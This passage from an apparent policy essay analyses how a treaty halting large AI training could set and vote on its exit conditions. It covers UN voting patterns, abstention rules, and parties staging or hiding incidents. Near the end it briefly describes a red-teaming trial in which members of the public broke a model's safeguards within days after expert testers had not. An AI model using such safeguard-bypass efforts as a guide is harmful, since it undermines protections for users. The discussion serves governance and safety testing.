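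The records suggest that a proposal's sponsor can affect how states vote on it. In February most American allies supported the UN panel, but in November most opposed a Russian text that would support it. This is an inference, since they gave other reasons and the texts were different. If it is right, a proposal to resume training could fail because of who made it, so a treaty might do better to have its secretariat put the question to a vote on a fixed timetable.

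How abstentions are counted would also matter. Russia's draft won 58% of the yes and no votes, but only 43% of the 183 states that took part voted for it. If abstentions had counted as no votes, as they did in the EU's votes on modified crops, the draft would have failed. A drafter who requires "two thirds" for resumption therefore has to specify whether abstaining states count in the total, particularly as states without their own AI testers may often abstain.

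States divided differently over military AI. Russia and the United States both opposed General Assembly resolutions on it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The American delegation warned of a regime designed to "institute centralized control over a critical technology", and it also voted against a resolution on the dangers of AI in the command of nuclear weapons. A halt would cover large models in both military and civilian use. Washington and Moscow might therefore vote the same way on resumption, each for military reasons, even though they took opposite sides in both votes on civilian institutions. Blocs change how many other votes are needed to reach any threshold, and these records suggest that the blocs would depend on how the proposal was worded.

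### Working on the exit condition

States and companies with an interest in the outcome can act before the vote. In June 2026 Finke warned that companies with money at stake would try to satisfy an exit condition regardless of its purpose, and that others might spend resources on keeping a halt in place after training had become safe. He wants exit conditions to track the real risk even when people try to manipulate them.

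One condition he considers for ending the halt is a period without serious AI incidents. Somebody who wanted the halt to continue could cause an incident, and somebody who wanted it to end could conceal one. Suppose the condition is two years without a serious incident, and that the chance of a clean record is 80% if training is safe and 30% if it is not.

| What interested parties do | Clean record, if training is safe | Clean record, if training is unsafe | Effect of a clean record on the odds of safety |
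|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 30% | multiplies them by 2.7 |
| Opponents of resumption stage an incident half the time | 40% | 15% | multiplies them by 2.7 |
| Supporters of resumption hide all incidents half the time | 90% | 65% | multiplies them by 1.4 |

Staged incidents make a clean record rarer, but a clean record is still equally good evidence that training is safe, so staging mostly prolongs the halt when it could safely end. Concealing real incidents makes unsafe training look safe much more often. A drafter who most fears ending the halt while training is unsafe should therefore put more effort into finding hidden incidents than into exposing staged ones.

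Manipulating the shared evidence does more damage than casting a biased vote. A government that always votes yes affects only one vote, but a doctored incident record misleads every government that reads it, including those with no interest in the outcome. In terms of Dietrich and List's model, manipulation makes the shared evidence misleading more often, and adding voters cannot correct this.

Finke notes that a fixed end date also gives everyone a known time to lobby governments over renewal, and that developers who expect the halt to lapse can spend its last years preparing to train. They could have chips and data ready on the day it ended, so the first models after the halt might be a much larger advance than the evidence available before the vote had covered. If ending the halt required a global AI project, and the treaty made a particular state's participation compulsory, that state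 could prolong the halt by staying out.

Some conditions would be harder to fake. Finke suggests that an expert council could judge solutions to a published list of research problems, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. A false proof is easier to expose than a hidden incident, but interested parties would lobby the council to put easy problems on the list.

A second possibility is to pay people to break a system's safeguards. In one trial that Finke describes, testers worked a total of 3,000 hours and none could produce harmful output in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to anyone, several people succeeded within five days. A government eager to resume would prefer the first group of testers. A treaty could instead let the states most opposed to resumption choose some of the testers. Those testers would have good reason to search hard, and any failure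 they found that others could repeat would count as evidence regardless of their motive.
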